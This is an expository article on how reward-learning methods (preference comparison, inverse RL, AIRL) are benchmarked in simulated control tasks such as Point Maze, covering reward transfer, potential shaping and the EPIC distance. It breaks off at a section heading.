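# Benchmarks for reward learning in simulated control tasks, and how well their results reproduce

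## How reward-learning methods are compared in simulation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to get a high numerical score. The reward function computes that score. A programmer can write this function for a board game or a video game, but for some tasks nobody can. Reward learning methods are meant for those tasks, and infer the function from what people do or prefer. Researchers mostly compare these methods on small simulated control tasks, such as moving a point around a wall, touching a target with a two-jointed arm, or making a flat, two-legged "cheetah" run. Each simulator comes with a reward function, which researchers can hide from the learning method and then use to evaluate the result. They nearly always do this by scoring a trained policy, but it is harder to draw conclusions about the learned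 reward from that score than it appears from the tables of results.

### Policies, rewards and returns

At each step the agent receives a description of the current state s and picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′. A policy is the rule for picking the action, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible action. Each transition has a reward, the number R(s, a, s′). An episode is one run from a starting state to the end, a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ a little below 1. Rewards of 1, 0 and 2 over three steps give a return of 3, or 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62 with γ = 0.9. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

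Every experiment involves two reward functions. The ground-truth reward is built into the simulator, and the reward model is a learned function, usually a small neural network, that replaces it during training. Reported returns are normally calculated with the ground-truth reward, whichever reward the agent trained on.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to show why one might learn a reward instead of writing it by hand. A driver trades off speed against following distance, stays away from the curb and pedestrians, may slightly prefer the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A written reward needs an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could drive but could not confidently state the weights. Engineers in this position adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.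 Copying a driver's path does not work either, because the traffic is different every time. A reward should carry over to new traffic, and Abbeel and Ng noted that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on treating it as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transferability is thus a large part of the reason for learning a reward and not just a policy, but testing one policy in one environment does not measure it.

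### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot, is easy to recognise but very hard to demonstrate. For such cases, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. People could also declare a tie or decline to compare the clips, and the pairs they declined to compare were excluded from the data. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

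Each clip shows a segment, a short stretch of trajectory. To get from choices between segments to a reward, one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If G₁ and G₂ are the sums of reward over the two segments, then

P(first preferred) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)).

If two segments have returns 2 and 1, then exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so the probability of preferring the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. If the returns are equal, the probability is 0.5. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict who wins.

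Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until these predicted probabilities agree with the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the first segment and 1.31 if they picked the second.

The formula uses only the difference between the two returns. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so for clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how well it fits the data. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned reward to have mean zero before training on it. Multiplying the reward does change the predictions, because a bigger gap between returns gives a probability closer to 0 or 1. Returns of 20 and 10, for example, give 0.99995. Nobody labels that reliably, so Christiano and colleagues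 assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, which turns the 0.73 into 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

### Learning from demonstrations

The other kind of data is a record of someone doing the task well. Inverse reinforcement learning takes this behaviour and looks for a reward function that makes it optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), identified the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Similarly, someone who walks down a corridor to a door might be collecting a reward at the door, collecting a small reward for each step forward, or escaping a penalty for standing near the entrance. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell used a heuristic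 that prefers the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin.

Abbeel and Ng built a training loop on a similar idea. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as "has just collided" or "is in the middle lane". The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin. It then trains an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below a small number ε. At that point, some mixture of the collected policies has nearly the same expected feature totals as the expert. Since the true return is a weighted sum of those totals, the mixture's return is within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm's final weights may still be wrong, as Abbeel and Ng acknowledged. They therefore proved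 in 2004 that a policy can match the expert's return even when the reward learned with it is not the expert's.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of this ambiguity remains even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons. They treat a data source as a function f, where f(R) is everything a learner could observe if R were the true reward. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish the two rewards. A second function g gives what the reward is used to compute, such as the optimal policy in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Because g depends on the environment, the same data can be enough to train a policy in one maze but not in another.

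McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that comparisons generally carry more information about the reward than demonstrations do. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) fitted one reward model to both comparisons and demonstrations, and beat a pure imitation baseline in seven of nine video games.

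### Simulators and synthetic labels

Researchers can check a reward-learning method against a known reward function in a simulator, but not on a household robot. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that if preferences come from some reward function r, an agent that learns from those preferences should collect a high return under r, ideally nearly as high as an agent trained on r directly. They used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks' rewards are simple functions of distances, positions and velocities.

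Hiding the reward can require changing the task. In the standard versions of several tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad even to an agent that never sees a reward. Christiano and colleagues replaced those endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about like the rest of the reward. They also removed the penalty for large motor torques, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

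When the reward is known, a script can also replace human labelers by computing preferences from it, which are called synthetic labels. In the 2017 experiments, the script always chose the segment with the higher return. McKinney and colleagues instead drew each label at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the ground-truth reward. Given segments with returns 2 and 1, their method picks the first about 73% of the time. Drawing labels this way ensures that the reward model's assumption about its teacher is correct, which isn't guaranteed with human labelers. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses a third method for single decisions, basing labels on each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is in the long run than what the optimal policy earns on average from the same state. These labels already include long-term consequences that a learner would otherwise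 have to work out, so "synthetic preferences" in two papers may not contain the same information.

Synthetic labels, which a script generates, save human time. Human feedback took Christiano and colleagues between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment, so they did only one run per task with it, while their synthetic curves average five runs. On the simulated robots, human labels were generally between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better, apparently because people were told to prefer an upright robot. For Reacher and Cheetah, one of the paper's authors provided the human feedback.

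A newer comparison gives a similar result, with one large exception. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists results on seven data sets, each over five seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). The average score is 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. But on one data set for a two-legged walker, the score falls from 108.1 to 90.8, a much larger drop than the average shows. Two of the other data sets have the same scripted score and spread, 57.6 ± 5.4, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

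Scripted teachers are still the norm. *LEMUR* (2026) adds one experiment with human teachers to its scripted ones, but those teachers were again the researchers themselves, who call the experiment a proof of concept. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a scripted teacher and adds noise to its answers, following a benchmark built around simulated teachers that make mistakes.

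### From data to a reported return

A typical experiment with preferences repeats four phases, which McKinney and colleagues describe in this order. The current policy, random at first, generates trajectories in the simulator. A person or a script labels pairs of trajectory segments. The researcher fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then improves the policy against the reward model, and the loop starts again with the new policy. At the end, the researcher runs the policy for some episodes and adds up the ground-truth reward.

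Most policy training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy on fresh batches of its own experience and limits how much each update can change it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

Collecting comparisons throughout training matters because the quality of a reward model depends on its data. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Training the policy and reward model together also makes it unclear which policy a reported return belongs to. It is usually the policy trained alongside the reward model, and a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward model can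 do far worse.

With 700 labels, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robots. With 1,400 synthetic labels, their agent scored slightly higher on the ground-truth reward than an agent trained directly on it. They suggested that the learned reward might be better shaped.

### Potential shaping

Shaping means adding extra rewards that guide the agent towards the goal. Suppose a corridor has a start S, a middle M and a goal G, where the episode ends. Entering G earns 10 and every other move earns 0, with γ = 0.9. The direct route S→M→G has a discounted return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the agent gets no reward until it reaches G by chance.

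A naive fix is to add a bonus of 4.5 for every arrival at M. The direct route is then worth 4.5 + 9 = 13.5. Walking back and forth between S and M forever is worth 4.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 23.7, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

Potential shaping avoids this problem. It assigns every state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′. For example, Φ could be 5 at M and 0 at S and G.

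| Transition | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→M | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| M→G | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
| M→S | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

The first step now gives a reward immediately. The direct route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and a trip to M and back is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. In general, the added terms cancel along a trajectory and leave only the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such additions never change which policies are optimal, and that any other kind of addition can do so in some environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

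This makes it hard to check a reward model by looking at its numbers. In the corridor, every entry differs between the two reward columns even though both describe the same task, so comparing them entry by entry would reject a perfect reward model. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that ignores shaping and scale, the EPIC distance, but most researchers judge a reward by how a policy trained on it behaves.

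### The rollout method and its errors

One way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy on it and examine the episodes, or rollouts, that the policy produces. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It dates back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning, but it is slow. On a toy task in which a point moves along a line, they needed over 16 minutes to train one policy with PPO, and they estimated that comparing five rewards with three seeds each would take more than four hours.

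The method produces false negatives when the reward model is good but policy training fails to optimise it, because the low return is then blamed on the reward. Researchers who have language models write reward functions face the same problem. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) trains and tests an agent five times on every candidate reward and on the simulator's default reward, so that a candidate isn't rejected because of one unlucky run. *R^2E* (2026) leaves PPO at the default settings of its robot simulators for every task, so that differences in outcome come from the rewards. But settings chosen for the default reward may work badly with a reward on another scale, which would again produce a false negative.

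*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026) provides artificial control problems whose optimal policy is given by a formula, so any shortfall from that policy comes from the training algorithm. However, the formula applies to the ground-truth reward, and an algorithm that does well on that reward can still fail to optimize a learned one. A simpler check, which works on any task with demonstrations, is to score the expert's and the trained policy's episodes with the reward model. If the expert's episodes score higher on average, the policy training has fallen short, even if the reward model is also flawed.

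False positives are harder to notice because the trained policy performs well. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. If the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned values are 2, 0 and 1, the trained policy goes to A and earns the maximum ground-truth return of 2, so the reward model gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, the same reward model leads the agent to C, where it earns 0, although B was available.

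Two rewards can produce the same behavior in one environment and different behavior in another, even if the layout stays the same. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a three-by-three grid that have the same best route as long as every move succeeds. Once the agent may slip, one of them makes it worth taking a penalty of 1 to walk further from a cell that carries a penalty of 4, and the other does not. This difference does not show up in rollouts on the grid without slipping. According to Gleave and colleagues, any test that treats the reward model as a black box has predictive power only on the transitions it visits, and a well-trained policy visits few. One remedy is to change the environment once the reward model is finished, train a new policy there, and see where it goes.

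## Point Maze as a test of whether a learned reward transfers

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind in a small maze. A point mass, a dot that moves in two dimensions, has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The way around is on the left during training and on the right in the test, so a policy that repeats its old route runs into the wall. The goal and the ground-truth reward stay the same, and only the dynamics change, meaning the rule that determines which state follows from each action.

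Fu and colleagues report only negative returns for this maze, as would happen if the agent received a penalty for every step it was away from the goal. Scores closer to zero are therefore better.

On their project page, Fu, Luo and Levine compare the usual evaluation, which never leaves the training environment, to testing on the training set.

### How AIRL learns a reward

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy against a classifier called the discriminator. The policy tries to behave like the expert, and the discriminator tries to tell the expert's transitions from the policy's. Its output D is the probability that a transition came from the expert, and it has a fixed form:

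D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability the current policy assigns to the action, and f is the function to be learned. If the policy picks an action 20% of the time and exp(f) is 0.6, then D = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

Each round of training first runs the policy to collect trajectories. The algorithm then adjusts f so that D rises on the expert's transitions and falls on the policy's. Next it computes the policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s) and comes to about 1.10 in the example. The −log π(a|s) term gives the policy more reward for actions it rarely takes, which keeps its behaviour varied. Finally, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy on this reward. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO.

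If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can do no better than D = 0.5. At that point f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is the expert's advantage function. Using the advantage as a reward reproduces the expert's behaviour in the training maze, but only because it assigns a high value to going left at the wall. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

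f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms are potential shaping, with h as the potential. h is meant to absorb everything specific to the training maze, such as which places lead quickly to the goal, leaving g as the reward to keep after training. If g also receives the action as an input, it can learn the advantage instead.

### Why the reward should depend only on the state

Potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics as long as it uses the state the agent actually reaches. But a reward that receives only the current state and the action has to include the potential of the state that the action led to during training, which is wrong once the dynamics change and the same action leads to a different state.

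Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both lead back to S. The ground-truth reward is 1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B. A second reward gives 1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b, and nothing for the way back. Under either reward, the agent always chooses a. If the two actions are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent trained on the ground-truth reward switches to b and still earns 1 per round trip, while an agent trained on the second reward keeps choosing a and loses 1 per round trip.

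When the ground-truth reward depends only on the state, Fu and colleagues proved that a learned reward with the right optimal policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state too. They also proved a result in the other direction, which is the one that justifies the method. A learned state-only reward equals the ground-truth reward plus a constant if three conditions hold:

- The ground-truth reward depends only on the state.
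- The learned reward has the same optimal policy as the ground-truth reward in the training environment, where "optimal" includes a bonus for varied actions.
- The training dynamics are decomposable. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, links carry over from one pair to the next, and every state must be linked to every other.

The constant is harmless unless the agent can end an episode early. For AIRL, the proof also assumes that transitions are deterministic and that training finds the best possible f. Then g is the ground-truth reward and h is the optimal value function, each up to a constant.

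The third condition excludes environments such as a chequerboard on which the agent must move to a neighbouring square every turn. Every move is between a black square and a white one, so no black square is linked to a white one. Adding 1 to the reward on black squares and subtracting 1 on white squares cancels out over every two moves, so no behaviour on this board can reveal the change. If the agent could later stand still, the change might lead it to stay on a black square.

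Fu and colleagues first checked the theory on random environments with 16 states and four actions, where acting in one state earned a reward of 1. The state-only version of AIRL recovered this reward, while the version whose reward also depended on actions recovered an advantage function. Under new random dynamics, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the other led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

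### The transfer experiment

In the maze, Fu and colleagues learned a reward with the wall in its first position, moved the wall, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. They compared AIRL with GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator judges whole trajectories, and gave each method both a state-only and a state-action reward. They also took a policy trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which puts no special structure on its discriminator and aims only to copy the expert, and ran it unchanged in the new maze. A second task repeated the test on a four-legged "ant" after disabling and shrinking its two front legs. The results in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* are means over five runs:

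| What was transferred | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Ground-truth reward, new policy | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the new policy scored within 0.4 of one trained on the ground-truth reward. With the state-action reward, it did slightly worse than GAIL's old policy, so learning that kind of reward was no better in this maze than copying behaviour. Transfer was less complete for the ant robot, which learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs but earned only about 41% as much as a policy trained on the ground-truth reward.

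The comparison with GAIL is less informative than it looks because GAIL's score comes from a policy that never trained in the new maze, while AIRL's comes from one that did. Fu and colleagues ruled out GAIL's discriminator as a reward because in theory it ends up at 0.5 everywhere, but they did not train a new policy on it.

AIRL's reward term g was also a linear function, not a neural network. If its inputs are the point's coordinates, it can only slope in one direction, so it cannot represent a path around a wall. That would make the maze an easy case for the state-only reward. The paper's plot of the learned reward shows little shaping, but the linear function could explain this as well as the theory does.

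Restricting the reward to the state can also lower performance. In Fu and colleagues' test of plain imitation on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL's return fell from 1839.8 with a state-action reward to 891.9 with a state-only one.

### Later tests of the claim

Fu and colleagues noted that a reward from the end of adversarial training mostly separates the expert from the latest policy and may no longer penalize the mistakes of earlier ones. This makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch on that reward. As a partial remedy, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained new policies on AIRL's rewards and got poor returns even with the wall in its original place.

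Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defended AIRL and attributed poor transfer to the algorithm that trains the policy. They repeated the test that moves the wall from one position to the other, and added a harder maze, PointMaze-Multi, as a second test environment, as well as an ant with legs twice as long. They ran five seeds in each setting. Rewards learned with PPO transferred well, and a new policy trained on them with SAC came close to one trained on the ground-truth reward in every test. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

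Yet SAC was better for imitation. On four standard locomotion tasks, AIRL learned faster with SAC than with PPO and reached higher returns, close to the expert's. The algorithm that gave the training-time policy a higher return therefore also gave a less transferable reward. This contradicts the paper's earlier remark that a good policy guarantees a good reward.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to SAC's entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied actions. In their derivation, the learned reward has an extra term that depends on the expert's action probabilities, and therefore on the training maze. The derivation assumes that the expert maximised plain return while the learner also received the bonus. In the 2017 proof, both receive the bonus and the term does not appear. Fu and colleagues also used an entropy bonus in the maze, with a weight of 1.0 compared with 0.1 on the locomotion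 tasks, and their reward transferred. The difference between PPO and SAC may be real, but the entropy bonus probably doesn't fully explain it.

They also found that the decomposability condition can hold even when the reward is ambiguous. Suppose a state leads to itself or to either of two dead ends, with probability 1/3 each. All three states are linked, so the condition holds. But if the agent has no control over which transition occurs, we can't infer from its behaviour how the three states compare, and the reward remains ambiguous. As a replacement, Zhang and colleagues propose that P − I must have a rank one below the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. This condition is also insufficient, because the chequerboard meets it whenever the expert can get from any square to any other, and its reward is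 still ambiguous.

Short training may partly explain the poor returns Gleave and colleagues got from AIRL. They trained it for one million steps, while Zhang and colleagues treat a Point Maze reward as learned only after four million. Zhang and colleagues then tested five randomly chosen checkpoints between four and five million steps, along with the final one, and all of them transferred well.

Other sources still repeat the original claim. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result that AIRL can identify a state-only reward up to a constant. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the open-source library `imitation` that Gleave and colleagues used, describes AIRL's reward as generalising better to changed dynamics than GAIL's. It adds that the expert must be stochastic. This is because f approaches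 the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Newer evidence from outside the maze supports the state-only reward but not the dismissal of GAIL. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) uses data on Arctic shipping routes and trains new PPO agents on frozen rewards. With a nonlinear AIRL reward, the agents reached goals held out from training in 59.1% of episodes, compared with 8.9% for random actions. The state-only g from AIRL's original form did best, at about 81%. A reward computed from GAIL's discriminator reached 61.7%, with a spread of 10.6 points, which makes it about as good as the nonlinear AIRL reward. These tests changed the goal rather than a wall, so they do not repeat the 2017 experiment exactly.

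Another approach varies the walls while the reward is being learned. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects demonstrations in randomly generated mazes and lets the algorithm choose which maze the expert should solve next. Letting the algorithm choose took fewer demonstrations than picking mazes passively, even with only five mazes to choose from. Choosing all the mazes in advance worked worse than the passive method, so the benefit seems to depend on seeing the earlier demonstrations before choosing the next maze.

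### Other mazes with nearly the same name

The maze with the moving wall has several names. It is "Shifting Wall" on the project page, while Gleave and colleagues use the names PointMaze-Train and PointMaze-Test, and Zhang and colleagues use PointMaze-Right and PointMaze-Left.

Maze2D is a different task. It belongs to D4RL, a collection of data sets for learning from recorded experience, which Fu and Levine also helped to create. The agent applies forces to a ball to move it through a closed maze. The Farama Foundation, which maintains open-source simulators, distributes data sets of this kind. Its data-set page, *Point Maze*, lists the ball's position and velocity as the observation. The reward can be sparse or dense. The recording is one continuous run to a series of random goals, cut into episodes wherever the ball reaches a goal.

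The Farama Foundation also rewrote the D4RL task for its Gymnasium-Robotics library, under the name PointMaze. According to its documentation page, *Point Maze*, the observation includes the goal's coordinates as well as the ball's position and velocity. The sparse reward is 1 within half a metre of the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the dense reward is exp(−distance). Episodes stop after a configurable number of steps, and reaching the goal either ends the episode or sets a new goal. Neither reward is ever negative, so a return like −8.82 cannot come from this version with its standard rewards. If reaching the goal ends the episode, an agent with the dense reward can earn more by hovering just outside the goal than by reaching it.

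Researchers then modify these tasks further:

- *Generalize and Guide* (2026) adds the positions of four balls to the observation in its Maze2D and runs episodes of 1,500 steps.
- *TW-CRL* (2025) replaces forces with direct displacements, adds traps that the agent cannot leave, and allows 100 steps in its U-shaped maze.
- *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) learns from 2,000 demonstrations in each of three Gymnasium-Robotics mazes.
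- *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) uses the name PointMaze for D4RL's U-shaped maze.

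## Four reward-learning methods compared on Point Maze

Gleave and colleagues trained new policies on AIRL's rewards as part of a comparison of four reward-learning methods in the maze with the moving wall. They were testing measures of the distance between two reward functions, and they state that they did not aim to evaluate the learning methods. They needed both good and bad reward models to check whether a small distance from the ground-truth reward predicts a high return.

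Regression, the simplest of the four methods, trains the network to predict the ground-truth reward of each transition. Real applications don't have these reward labels, so regression mainly shows how well a network of this size can represent the reward. In preference comparison, a script uses the ground-truth reward to compare short trajectories, and the network learns from these comparisons. The other two methods, AIRL with a state-only reward and AIRL with a state-action reward, both learned from 100,000 time steps of demonstrations by a PPO policy trained on the ground-truth reward.

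Regression and preference comparison received new labels throughout training, on transitions from the kind of distribution that Gleave and colleagues also used to compute distances. AIRL received no labels and trained only on transitions from the expert and its own policy. This difference favours the first two methods, probably more in the distances than in the returns.

### Returns in the two mazes

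Gleave and colleagues froze each reward model and used PPO to train new policies on it, with nine seeds in each maze. The table lists the mean ground-truth returns of these policies, and the returns of the policies AIRL trained alongside its rewards.

| Reward | Training-time policy | New policy, training maze | New policy, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
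| Preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Because AIRL's results varied so much between runs, Gleave and colleagues trained it with five seeds and kept the run with the highest ground-truth return. They acknowledge that this biases the results in AIRL's favour, and AIRL still did worst. But the bias may be smaller than it sounds. They probably selected by the return of the training-time policy, which would pick the best imitator of the five and not necessarily the best reward. The nine seeds also cover only policy training. Each AIRL row depends on a single reward model, so the confidence intervals for these returns don't include the variation between AIRL runs.

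### Why the training-time policy did so much better

With the state-only reward, AIRL's training-time policy scored −5.43, within the 95% confidence interval for policies trained on the ground-truth reward (−6.04 to −4.46). New policies trained on the same state-only reward scored −27.3. Reporting only the first score would have made this reward look nearly perfect.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is reasonable on the transitions that the training-time policy takes, but not on those that a policy trained from scratch takes. This fits Fu and colleagues' remark that a reward from the end of adversarial training may no longer penalise early mistakes. The training-time policy has already learned to avoid those mistakes and needs only small corrections from the final reward. A new policy starts by moving randomly, in parts of the maze where the final reward may be almost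 arbitrary. The researcher keeps only the final reward, but the training-time policy's return reflects the whole series of rewards it trained on.

The first version of the paper, from June 2020, has quite different numbers. For the state-action reward, Gleave and colleagues found almost no gap in the training maze between the training-time policy (−6.69) and new policies (−6.91), but new policies fell to −28.5 with the wall moved. With the state-only reward, scores were worse in the maze where AIRL learned it (−28.5) than in the test maze (−11.7).

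In that version, AIRL trained for about a tenth as long, and some PPO settings were different. Longer adversarial training may fit a reward more narrowly to the expert's route, which would explain why the state-action gap in the training maze appears only in the final version. But with so few reward models, this could also be chance. It is hard to see another reason why a reward would work better in an unfamiliar maze than in the one it was learned in.

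### Why a learned reward can beat the true one

In the test maze, policies trained on the preference reward scored −5.04, higher than the −6.59 scored by policies trained on the ground-truth reward. The 95% intervals, −5.22 to −4.88 and −7.14 to −5.82, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance variation among the nine seeds.

The ground-truth reward defines the task, so the learned reward cannot describe it better. No policy can earn more ground-truth return than the optimum, so the policies trained on the ground truth must have ended up at least 1.55 below it on average. PPO therefore didn't fully solve the test maze. The preference reward may have been easier to optimise, either because it contains helpful shaping or because its scale suits PPO's settings.

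This advantage also disappears in the first version, where Gleave and colleagues report −6.05 for the ground truth and −7.02 for preferences in the test maze. Changes to the training setup can reverse differences of one or two points in Point Maze, so differences that small are weak evidence about the reward. A difference of 20 points is much harder to explain by changes to the setup.

### How EPIC compares two rewards

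The EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) needs no policy training. It removes potential shaping first, by converting each reward R into a canonical form C:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s when the action is drawn from a distribution over actions and the next state is drawn independently from a distribution over states. Likewise, m(s′) is the average for s′, and M is the average of m over states drawn from the same state distribution. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward of every transition out of s by the same amount, so the first term and m(s) fall equally and the changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way.

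Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and one action, with γ = 0.5 and both states equally likely. Arriving at Y earns a reward of 1, and arriving at X earns 0. We then shape this reward with a potential of 2 at Y and 0 at X.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X→Y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Y→X | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Y→Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

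Under the original reward, the average reward for leaving either state is 0.5, and so is the overall average. The canonical reward of X→Y is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Under the shaped reward, the average is 1 for leaving X, −1 for leaving Y, and 0 overall. The canonical reward of X→Y is again 0.5, from 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0.

The second step removes scale. EPIC converts the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards into the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. In the example, the raw reward columns have a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of 0.38, while the canonical rewards are identical, so their distance is 0. EPIC gives a distance of 0.27 for the two rewards on the three-by-three grid, which can be distinguished from rollouts only if the agent may slip.

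Gleave and colleagues computed the correlation on 32,768 transitions drawn from the coverage distribution. The averages have to be estimated in a continuous maze, so they replaced each one with the mean over a second sample of 32,768 state-action pairs. This requires just over a billion evaluations of each reward, most of them for jumps between unrelated states, which the agent could never make. Each evaluation takes little compute. With 4,096 transitions and 4,096 pairs, 25 comparisons on a toy task of a point moving along a line took 17 seconds, and the 95% intervals were at most 0.023 wide.

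### Two simpler measures

Gleave and colleagues also built two baselines. One of them, episode return correlation (ERC), computes each episode's return under both rewards and takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. It is easy to implement, and it works if all episodes share the same start state and the same end state, because shaping then adds the same constant to every return.

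The ERC distance can be misleading when starting states are random. Suppose episodes start at either X or Y, and someone adds the same enormous potential at X to two unrelated rewards. Every return from X drops by a huge amount under both rewards, so their returns become almost perfectly correlated and the ERC distance approaches 0. If the potentials have opposite signs, it approaches 1. On the toy task, which has random starts, the ERC distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56. However, ERC reflected the direction of movement on Hopper, a one-legged robot, while EPIC did not. The ERC distance between running and backflipping was smaller when both rewards favoured the same direction, whereas the EPIC distance was about 0.71 regardless of direction.

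The other baseline is the nearest point in the equivalence class (NPEC). It finds the rescaled and shaped version of the first reward that is closest to the second, then divides that distance by the distance between the second reward and the nearest version of a zero reward. The result should lie between 0 and 1, but the search trains a neural network to find the best potential and can stop too early. NPEC gave 0.58 instead of 0 for a pair of equivalent rewards on the toy task, and its estimates in the maze go as high as 2.7. The result can also depend on which reward comes first.

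### The distances in the maze

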